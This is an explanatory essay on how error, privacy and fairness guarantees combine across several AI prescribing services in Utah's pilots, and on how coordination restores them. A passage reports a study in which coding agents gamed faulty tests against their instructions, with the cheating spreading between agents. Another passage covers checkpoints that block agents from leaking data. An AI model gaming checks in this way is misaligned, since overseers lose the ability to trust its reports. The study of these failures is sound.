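In the memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options for the electronic health record kept by a patient's regular, in-person provider:

- **Require it.** The system could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a clinician, who would start a new one.
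- **Encourage it.** On the first or second visit, the system would recommend sharing the record or booking the appointment. Patients could decline, and the company would note their reasons.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option. It cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that other prescribers often work without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, using only the prescription on file. The office conceded that this comparison is not a complete defence, because a pharmacist sees the patient in person and a full record matters most for long-term illness. Slides from the State of Utah list improved record and continuity-of-care requirements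 among the changes to the pilot, but give no details.

The memorandum considers only Doctronic, and even the strictest option would do little about write skew. A full health record would help with many of the errors a single system can make. But a record kept by the patient's regular clinic wouldn't necessarily include a renewal that another company approved a few hours earlier, and might add it later than the pharmacy database would. To prevent write skew, a system needs the other systems' latest decisions before it acts.

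The office's argument that the formulary already leaves out the riskiest drugs has a similar limit. It may hold for each drug considered separately, but removing risky drugs one at a time doesn't remove risky combinations of those that remain, and sertraline, naproxen and acetaminophen are all on the formulary.

In ordinary prescribing, two doctors at different clinics can also renew interacting drugs for one patient on the same day. AI services could make such overlaps more frequent by cutting the wait for a renewal from weeks to minutes, so that a patient could get several from different companies in one evening. The pilots are small so far, and few patients are likely to have used two of the services.

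The pilots' routine checks might not reveal a joint failure. Each company's physicians would probably see only what their own system had gathered. One could reasonably approve the naproxen and another the sertraline, and both cases would count as agreement with the AI. The companies also report to the state separately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says these reports cover each tool's performance and are not for sharing identifiable patient records. This protects privacy, but it also means the state can't use the reports to find patients who are in both pilots. Doctronic's agreement with the office also exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and make them available to patients, so a patient might have no record of the renewal to show the next service.

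## How do error, privacy and fairness guarantees combine across systems?

The two acetaminophen renewals broke a joint rule even though neither system made an error. Guarantees about each system's own errors are easier to combine, mainly by using the union bound. Under this bound, the chance of at least one breach is at most the sum of the separate chances, as in the first section's example of 1,000 renewals by one system.

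### Adding up error rates

Suppose ten AI systems each make one decision about a patient, and each breaks its own rule with probability at most 1 per cent. Then:

> P(at least one breach) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10

This holds no matter how the systems depend on each other, because dependence only changes how much their errors overlap. If all ten fail on exactly the same patients, 1 per cent of patients experience a breach. If the systems are independent, the figure is 9.6 per cent, and if no two ever fail on the same patient, it is 10 per cent.

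Uncertainty about the error rates also adds up. If reviewers have established each system's 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence, they can have only 50 per cent confidence that all ten limits hold. To reach 95 per cent for all ten, they need 99.5 per cent for each system, which takes 528 error-free decisions per system instead of 299.

The bound covers only breaches of each system's own rule. In the acetaminophen example, the bound could correctly be zero even though the patient takes too much. Adding "the total dose is too high" to the list of events would require a limit on that event's probability, which testing each system alone can't provide.

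Prediction sets combine in the same way. Suppose three services each handle one of a patient's drugs, using conformal sets with 90 per cent coverage. Each misses 10 per cent of the time, so all three sets are guaranteed to be right only at least 70 per cent of the time. To raise that guarantee to 90 per cent, each service must cut its miss rate to 3.3 per cent. That takes at least 29 judged requests per service instead of nine, and it makes the sets larger, which sends more cases to physicians.

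The three sets might instead all answer the same question about one drug. Keeping only the answers that appear in all three sets again guarantees at least a 70 per cent chance of keeping the right one. Keeping those that appear in at least two raises the guarantee to 85 per cent, because the right answer is then lost only if at least two sets miss it. In 100 cases, the three systems together miss the right answer at most 30 times on average, which is enough to lose it in at most 15 cases.

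### Why a second checker may add little

The union bound holds even when errors overlap, but overlap matters a great deal when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous renewals. If their errors are independent, 0.25 per cent of dangerous renewals get past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If they miss the same renewals, 5 per cent get past both, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

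Between these extremes, the rate depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between the checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss together:

> P(both miss) = 0.0025 + 0.0475 × ρ

The e-commerce study *SynthAVE* (2026) provides some realistic values for error correlation. It used 21 combinations of language model and prompt to judge product labels, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

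| Correlation | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.34 | 1.9% |
| 0.53 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate.

Two checkers that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each checker misses 1 per cent of easy cases and 41 per cent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each then misses 5 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of case, both checkers miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7 per cent, of all cases, about seven times the figure for full independence. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of a program, run through a million tests, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

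*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) says hospitals should measure how often a clinician and an AI model are wrong on the same case before they let the model check the clinician. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 per cent and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5 per cent.

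One proposal is to reject a model if two checkers are both wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and to require more cases if the confidence interval includes that limit. But a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Joint errors are rare, so showing that two checkers are independent takes far more data than showing that each is accurate.

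### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second opinion from another model may therefore become less independent.

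Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 99.99 per cent. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

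> effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With n = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

For three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine how often all of them fail on the same case. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of case. In one arrangement, all three checkers miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other kinds, which the other two checkers catch. In another, no checker misses the first kind, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In both arrangements, each checker misses half the cases and each pair misses a quarter together. But all three together miss a quarter of the cases in the first arrangement and none in the second.

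*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in real data. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair of them predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. A regulator who relies on several checkers should therefore count the cases that all of them miss.

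The closest medical evidence is from radiology. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 34 models and grouped some of the models in threes. On average, all three members of a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9 per cent of questions. If three models had the average error rate of the 34 and erred independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.9 per cent of questions, and they would not always choose the same wrong answer. Letting the models consult a radiology reference site raised the rate of shared wrong answers slightly, to 6.5 per cent, perhaps partly because all three read the same retrieved text.

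Correlation also varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But models from those two families had a correlation of only 0.12 on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Buying from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee independence, and a measurement on one task may not apply to another.

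Physicians and models seem to complement each other better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 51 per cent across all cases, so their errors still overlap. The models tested were much older than today's.

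### When systems see each other's work

All these measurements treat the systems as separate. If one system receives another's answer, any independence they had can disappear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 physicians in which an AI model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's diagnoses, but often failed to do so. In the later published analysis, cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first.

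AI agents can also learn to break rules from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass anyway.

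When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier code, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat and 4 per cent among those whose record contained only honest work.

Catching the cheats did not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, with unlabelled code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

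Two independent agents that each cheat 7 per cent of the time would both cheat in about 0.5 per cent of cases. If the second agent sees that the first agent's cheating was accepted, and then cheats 94 per cent of the time, both cheat in about 6.6 per cent of cases. The union bound still holds, but it requires each agent's error rate in actual use, which testing the agent alone does not measure.

Cheating doesn't always spread from one system to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming. Nobody knows whether a prescribing system would be influenced in the same way, for instance by treating another service's renewal in the pharmacy database as a sign that the drug is suitable.

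### Privacy guarantees

Hospitals that publish patient data for research often anonymise it in groups. Under a rule called k-anonymity, they blur details such as age and postcode until each patient looks the same as at least k − 1 others. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows how two such releases can together expose a patient. In its example, an employer knows that Alice is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited two hospitals. The employer finds the group that matches her in each release.

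| Release | Conditions in Alice's group |
|---|---|
| First hospital | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Second hospital | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

AIDS is the only diagnosis in both groups, so the employer still learns that she has it. Each hospital followed its own rule correctly, with groups of four and six.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census databases, with occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people, and anonymised the samples separately in groups of at least five. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of these people in one database and 60 per cent in the other.

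Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding random noise to whatever an organisation publishes. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

> P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

Here ε measures how much privacy a person can lose, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0.1, changing Alice's record can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. If two hospitals add their noise independently, the probability of a pair of results is the product of the separate probabilities. The factors multiply too, so the limits add:

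> e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Ten releases with ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 1. Suppose Alice's employer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has AIDS, and her condition is unrelated to other patients'. After all ten releases, that estimate can rise to at most 2.7 per cent, whatever else the employer knows about the other patients, whereas the two k-anonymous releases raised it to 100 per cent.

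As with the union bound, the total ε can become too large for the guarantee to be useful. Ten releases with ε = 1 allow a combined factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A hospital controls only its own share of the total and may not know how many others have published data about the same patient. Adding less noise makes the data more useful but raises ε.

Some other privacy measures have no such rule for adding up. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that a statistical agency might have to abandon a planned release because it interacts with earlier ones, even if each release is low-risk on its own.

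### Fairness guarantees

One definition of fairness is that similar people should have similar chances. If two patients differ by an amount D in the respects that matter for a decision, their probabilities of a positive decision may differ by at most D. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems can each satisfy this definition but violate it together when they compete for the same people.

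Suppose a clinic can make one phone call to each patient this month. One AI system offers asthma reviews and another offers bowel-cancer screening. Ana has severe asthma and Ben has mild asthma, so the first system selects her with probability 0.8 and him with probability 0.2. They need the screening equally, and the second system selects each with probability 0.5. If both systems select the same patient, the asthma review takes priority. Their chances of being offered screening are:

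> Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10
>
> Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

Ben is four times as likely as Ana to get a screening offer, though they need it equally. Changing the priority rule wouldn't solve the general problem. Dwork and Ilvento show that, for almost any two tasks and any way of settling ties, some pair of separately fair systems gives an unfair result when combined. Their simplest remedy is to choose one task at random for each patient before either system decides. With equal odds, Ana and Ben would each have a 25 per cent chance of a screening offer, but the clinic would make fewer calls overall.

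Fairness between groups can also fail, even when patients aren't competing. Suppose, to adapt another of their examples, that a renewal service approves 75 per cent of suitable requests from each of two groups of patients. In the first group, every patient has a 75 per cent chance of approval. In the second, half the patients have a 50 per cent chance and half are certain to be approved. If everyone applies to two such services that decide independently, 93.75 per cent of the first group get at least one approval, but only 87.5 per cent of the second do.

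### Refused by every system

If the two services used the same model and always gave the same answer, a second application would never help anyone, so the groups would be equal again at 75 per cent. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker "outcome homogenisation". Suppose three services each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of suitable patients. All three would refuse about one suitable patient in 8,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if they shared a model and its mistakes.

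Using different models reduces this problem less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any of them, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

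Bommasani reports that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Shared training data may be a particular concern in medicine because, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), healthcare algorithms draw disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York.

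Researchers disagree about how harmful a shared algorithm is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk that someone is excluded by every decision-maker. They add that a single system that combines many algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately.

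Kim and colleagues also found an advantage for applicants. When all employers used one model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. That advantage depends on employers competing for a limited number of people, so it doesn't apply to prescriptions, where a patient needs only one renewal and doesn't take it from anyone else.

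Sharing one model across prescribing services can make it harder for patients to get a dangerous prescription by trying several services. Suppose ten services each wrongly approve 1 per cent of dangerous requests. A patient who keeps applying until one approves succeeds up to 10 per cent of the time if the services make different mistakes, but only 1 per cent of the time if they all make the same ones. However, a patient whom the shared model wrongly refuses can't get help from another service, and depends on a physician to correct the mistake.

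## What can restore a guarantee over several systems?

Separate prescribing services can keep a joint rule if they coordinate. Some methods need only one agreement, made before any patient arrives, while others need a shared record that every service checks before each decision. Less coordination takes fewer resources and leaves fewer parts that can fail, but it usually means refusing more requests that would have been safe.

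### Splitting the limit in advance

In the acetaminophen example, two services each renewed 2.6 g a day, and the patient ended up with 5.2 g against a limit of 4 g. The simplest remedy is to give each service a limit of its own, such as 2 g. If system i never renews more than Lᵢ for any patient, the joint rule holds as long as:

> L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ 4 g

Each service can enforce its share by checking only its own past renewals. No service relies on the national database for this rule, so it doesn't matter how out of date the database is. The split replaces a rule that fails the invariant confluence test with several that pass.

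The drawback is that each service refuses some safe requests. Suppose a patient with arthritis takes 3 g of acetaminophen a day, all of it prescribed through one service. Renewing the prescription would be safe, but the service has to refuse because 3 g exceeds its share. In the original example, the services would refuse both 2.6 g prescriptions, although either would have been safe alone. People who use a single service lose the most, and that is probably almost everyone in the Utah pilots.

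An unequal split of 3 g and 1 g would help the arthritis patient at one service but not at the other. The shares also shrink as more services join. With three services, an equal share is 1.33 g, which allows two 650-milligram tablets a day. With four, it is 1 g, which allows only one, and the first three services must lower their limits before the fourth opens. The patient's own doctor and acetaminophen bought in a shop also need shares, and nobody can enforce the share for shop purchases.

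Services can recover some of the waste by lending each other unused allowance. Patrick O'Neil described a similar method for databases, called escrow, in 1986. To renew 3 g, a service requests 1 g of that patient's allowance from the other. The lender must lower its own limit before the borrower raises its limit. If the confirming message never arrives, 1 g goes unused, but the total stays within the limit. The services need to communicate only about patients whose requests exceed one service's share.

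Because a total is a number, it is easier to divide between services than a ban on a combination. Suppose again that no patient may take an SSRI and an NSAID together without a clinician's review. Giving one service the SSRIs and the other the NSAIDs would repeat the arrangement that failed.

### Contracts between services

A contract states what a system assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. For example, the general service could guarantee that it will never renew an NSAID. The psychiatric service could then renew sertraline without having to account for a naproxen order it can't yet see, because the two services could no longer combine the two drugs.

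*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a small problem with the same structure. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only rule is that they must not both choose 1. For example, 1 could mean "renew sertraline" for the first agent and "renew naproxen" for the second. Without a contract, each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, so both must always choose 0 and neither drug gets renewed. If a contract requires the second agent always to choose 0, the first is free to choose 1. The second agent then can't renew naproxen for patients who need it, so someone has to decide which renewals matter more.

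That promise is unconditional. Others depend on what the other system does, and they can be circular. Suppose service A promises to stay within 2 g if B does, and B promises to stay within 2 g if A does. Write G(A) for "A stays within 2 g" and G(B) for the same statement about B:

> G(B) → G(A), and G(A) → G(B)

Both statements are true whether both services stay within 2 g or neither does, so they prove nothing about the total.

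The solution is to add time. Each service promises to comply at the next step if both have complied at every step so far. Someone also checks that both comply at the start:

> Both comply at step 0.
>
> If both comply up to step t, both comply at step t + 1.

A breach is now impossible, by induction over time. If there were any breaches, one would have to come first. Both services would have complied until then, so each would still be bound by its promise, which rules out that first breach.

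Adalat and colleagues use a computer to certify all the promises at once. The computer starts with a finite model of every situation the agents could be in and removes those in which an agent has already broken a promise. For each remaining situation, it looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of listed actions leads to a situation still in the set. It removes any situation that has no such lists, and repeats the search until there are none left to remove. A contract passes if the promises together imply the joint rule and the starting situation is still in the set.

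The theorem is that if every agent then keeps to its own list, the joint rule always holds, because the agents start inside the set and every permitted combination of actions keeps them there. They don't have to communicate while acting, but each must be able to work out its current list from what it can observe. A prescribing service fails this condition if its list depends on another company's renewal that it can't see.

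Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with two or three agents in the standard versions. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A door-holder might walk off, so a cautious shield keeps the runner away from the doors. Once the holders promise to stay, the runner can go through.

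In three of the six tasks, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen rule without contracts. In the other three, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary separate shields, and came closer to the results of a central controller. But few candidate contracts were usable. In a car-following task, 22 of 12,001 passed, and in a food-gathering task, 390 of 4,097 did. The tasks are small games with completely known rules, and a model of real patients and their requests would be much harder to write.

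Agents in these experiments could change contracts only when a game restarted, but a patient's treatment doesn't restart. Suppose Utah told the psychiatric service to stop renewing SSRIs and allowed the general service to begin renewing NSAIDs. A patient could have received a 90-day supply of sertraline the day before, so the general service would have to wait 90 days before relying on the new contract.

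Timing causes a further difficulty. VACS is a framework for panels of AI agents that answer questions together, including medical ones. In *VACS* (2026), Zhang, Goel and Ahmad rest their guarantee on three conditions:

- Each agent keeps its promise if its assumptions about the others are true.
- The promises together make all those assumptions true.
- The promises together imply the joint rule.

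The first two are circular in the way described above, and the proof again uses induction, this time over rounds. The proof requires the agents to act in lockstep, and Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover updates at other times.

Patients don't make requests in rounds, and in the acetaminophen example system B acted without having seen A's order. Induction over rounds doesn't cover this case, because it requires B to have seen the results of one round before acting in the next. An unconditional promise, such as "never more than 2 g", isn't affected, because it doesn't refer to anyone else's recent decisions.

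Proofs about several agents are still unusual. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that work on multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

### One checkpoint with a shared record

Services that must respond to each other's latest decisions can send every order through one checkpoint, which keeps a record of each patient's orders. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a theorem about such a checkpoint for AI agents in companies. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak a file by doing both. The checkpoint therefore records the types of action already taken and blocks any action that would complete a pair listed as forbidden.

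Suppose the list contains, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Then, by the theorem, no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Such an outcome would need both actions in a listed pair, but whichever action came first would already be on the record, so the checkpoint would block the second.

With the pair "SSRI, NSAID" on the list, the checkpoint would stop whichever order arrived second, sertraline or naproxen, and send it to a clinician. A limit on total dose needs a running sum instead of a list, but the same argument applies. The theorem relies on three assumptions.

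The first is that the list is complete. Muruaga tested the checkpoint on 544 simulated attempts to steal data. None succeeded with the complete list, but 39.9 per cent did when one pair was missing. The actions also need the right labels. In another test, 60 of 400 attacks got through because two kinds of tool had the wrong label. A pharmacy system could make the same mistake by recording a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen only as a decongestant.

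Some dangerous combinations involve three drugs, such as an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID. Muruaga's checkpoint can also block longer sequences, but it treats them as ordered. Since a patient could start the three drugs in any order, the list would need six entries for this one combination.

The second assumption is that the checkpoint handles one decision at a time. If it checks two orders at once, it checks each before the other is on the record, which makes write skew possible again. Orders need not wait long. On an otherwise idle laptop, 99 per cent of Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds, not counting network delays. Rules about drug combinations also concern one patient at a time, so only orders for the same patient have to wait for each other.

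The third is that the list stays fixed during a session. For prescriptions, a session would have to last as long as the treatment. If the state added a pair of drugs to the list, some patients would already be taking both, each approved correctly under the old list. Someone would have to search the record to find those patients.

Muruaga's checkpoint also keeps no record after a session ends. In one test, an attacker read the data in one session and sent it in another, and the checkpoint allowed both. Two prescribing companies would look like two sessions, so their checkpoint would need one lasting record per patient. It would also need a rule for when to remove a drug from that record. The patient might still have sertraline tablets at home if the drug were removed too early, but could never get another automated NSAID renewal if it stayed on the record forever.

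A checkpoint of this kind also blocks some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, strict enforcement lowered the agent's completion rate for the user's task by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

### Pharmacists and insurers as checkpoints

Most American prescriptions already go through two checks. The pharmacy's software compares a new drug with the others that pharmacy has dispensed to the patient. If the patient has insurance, the claims system compares it with drugs the insurer has paid for at any pharmacy. The pharmacy normally submits the claim before the patient collects the drug, so a second claim later the same evening could trigger a warning about the first drug, which would shorten the dangerous gap considerably.

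A pharmacy may have no record of a drug that a competitor dispensed, and an insurer has no record of a drug the patient paid for in cash. Acetaminophen and naproxen are cheap and sold without a prescription, so purchases of them may not appear in either record. Most US states run a shared database of dispensed controlled substances, which shows that a shared record is feasible, but the Utah pilots exclude those drugs.

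A warning also protects the patient only if someone acts on it. In 2016 reporters from the Chicago Tribune took prescriptions for dangerous pairs of drugs to 255 pharmacies. In 52 per cent of the tests, the pharmacy sold both drugs without mentioning the interaction, even though it had both prescriptions. Several chains promised changes afterwards, so the rate may be lower now.

Doctors' prescribing software has a similar problem. A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and co-authors found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. In a 2009 study of more than 230,000 alerts, Thomas Isaac and co-authors found that prescribers accepted 9.2 per cent of those about drug interactions. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since many alerts concern combinations that the doctor has considered and chosen. But the theorem requires a checkpoint that blocks actions,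 so it doesn't apply to one that people routinely override.

This makes the first assumption hard to reconcile with ordinary practice. A complete list produces many alerts, and people who see many alerts stop reading them. A checkpoint for AI services could avoid this by automatically blocking listed combinations and escalating them to a physician, but every harmless combination on the list would then take up the physician's time. The list therefore needs to contain every dangerous combination and few harmless ones.

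### A pump that needs permission to run

Engineers have verified a checkpoint for two medical devices, a pain-relief pump and a pulse oximeter. The pump gives a hospital patient a dose when they press a button, and too much of the drug can stop their breathing. The oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the oxygen in their blood. Both devices can work as designed while the patient overdoses, because the pump has no information about oxygen and the oximeter can't stop the pump.

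Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, verified a design that joins them through a supervisor, a program that reads the oximeter and controls the pump. They divided the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions. A detailed simulation gave the shortest time in which a patient could pass through the alarming region and become critical. The pump must take effect within that time. Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, a set of slides on the project, list the worst-case delays:

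| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
| Pump's response to the command | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 |
| Change in the drug's effect on the patient | 10 |
| Total | 13.8 |

If a patient takes at least 13.8 seconds to go from alarming to critical, the pump stops in time. The researchers put these timings into a simpler model and had a program check all the model's possible behaviours. The program proved that the patient never becomes critical, that the pump stops whenever the patient enters the alarming region, and that oxygen recovers after falling below a set level. The guarantee depends on the patient model, which in the slides is a single equation, and the researchers wanted a more realistic one.

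A network failure could prevent a stop command from reaching the pump. The supervisor therefore sends permission to run for a limited time instead of "start" and "stop" commands, and the pump stops by itself unless a new permission arrives. Suppose a patient takes at least 60 seconds (an invented figure) to go from alarming to critical. In the worst case, the patient enters the alarming region just after the last good reading, and the network fails just after the permission arrives. The delays still add up to 13.8 seconds, so each permission can last at most 60 − 13.8 = 46.2 seconds.

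According to *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, a later design sends each device several commands in advance. If the network fails, the device works through them and then switches to a fail-safe mode. Like any design with a single checkpoint, this one assumes that the checkpoint, here the supervisor, is trustworthy.

Stopping the pump is a good fail-safe because a few minutes of pain is much less dangerous than an overdose. Mangharam and Pappas point out that controlling blood glucose has no such easy fallback, since both high and low levels cause harm. Withholding a prescription is also safer for some drugs than for others. A patient can usually wait for an allergy tablet, but missing several days of a blood thinner can cause a stroke.

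Even a good interlock protects only the patients connected to it. *PCA Overdose*, on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, explains that oximeters were often too expensive for ordinary wards or gave too many false alarms. With an interlock, each false alarm would also interrupt the patient's pain relief.

### The limits of automatic design

There is no general method for turning a regulator's joint rules into a separate program for each company. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) proves that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can correctly answer, for every possible set of rules, whether suitable programs exist. This is true even for just two programs that receive separate inputs and don't communicate.

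In the proof, the rules require each program to write out the steps of a chosen computation when it receives a signal. The rules compare the programs' outputs, and neither program knows when the other received its signal, so the only way to be sure of passing every comparison is to write out the real computation. A general design method could therefore determine whether any computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

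Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that automatic design of several programs is possible for every set of rules exactly when no two of the programs each receive information that the other can't deduce. Doctronic's chatbot and Legion's each have private conversations with patients, so automatically designing both together isn't possible for every set of rules.

There are two ways to restore the guarantee. One is to give one company's system everything the other company's system receives, and sharing in that one direction is enough. The second is to leave one company's program unchanged and design only the other around it, which is roughly what happens when a new service has to work with an existing one.

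The result rules out a universal method, but many particular problems are easy. Splitting 4 g into two shares of 2 g took one line of arithmetic. A computer can check finished programs against the joint rules if the programs have finite memory, so engineers can propose a design and then verify it. Adalat and colleagues do this by testing a limited list of candidate contracts. If none passes, a suitable contract may still exist outside the list.

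### When a service loses its connection

A shared record is useful only while the services can reach it. For any joint rule that fails the invariant confluence test, a service that loses its connection must either wait or risk breaking the rule. Better software can't remove this trade-off. Eric Brewer proposed a general form of it, known as the CAP theorem, in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002.

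Renewals can often wait. If the record is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, outages total about nine hours a year, and most patients ask for a refill before they run out. During an outage, the service can keep enforcing rules about single orders, such as the ban on controlled drugs.

When the limit is on a total dose, services can prepare for an outage by reserving shares of it. Each may keep renewing up to its share while disconnected, as in the 2 g split. But the shares must add up to no more than 4 g when the connection fails. If A has used the shared record to renew 3 g, B must already have lowered its share to 1 g. Otherwise B could add 2 g during the outage and take the patient to 5 g.

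Some patients will have run out of a drug they can't safely stop. Supplying more before the service can reconnect and check means giving up the guarantee for that decision, so the service has to weigh the risk of a breach against the harm of a delay. It could reduce the harm from a breach by supplying three days' tablets instead of 90, which would give it time to check before the patient needs more.

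## Would regulators accept such guarantees, and who answers for joint effects?

Regulators of medical products usually decide which risks are worth taking, and they rely mainly on tests and clinical data. The FDA, the European Union and Utah all use statistical evidence, but none requires a mathematical proof.

### What counts as evidence

The FDA's general standard for a medical device is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under its regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. It is effective if a significant portion of the intended patients get clinically significant results. The regulations list kinds of valid evidence, from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, but not mathematical proof.

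A manufacturer may still use a proof to help show that its software meets its requirements, but the FDA has no general rule about which tests a proof can replace. In aviation, a 2011 standard called DO-333 sets out when a maker of flight software may use a proof instead of a test, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises it.

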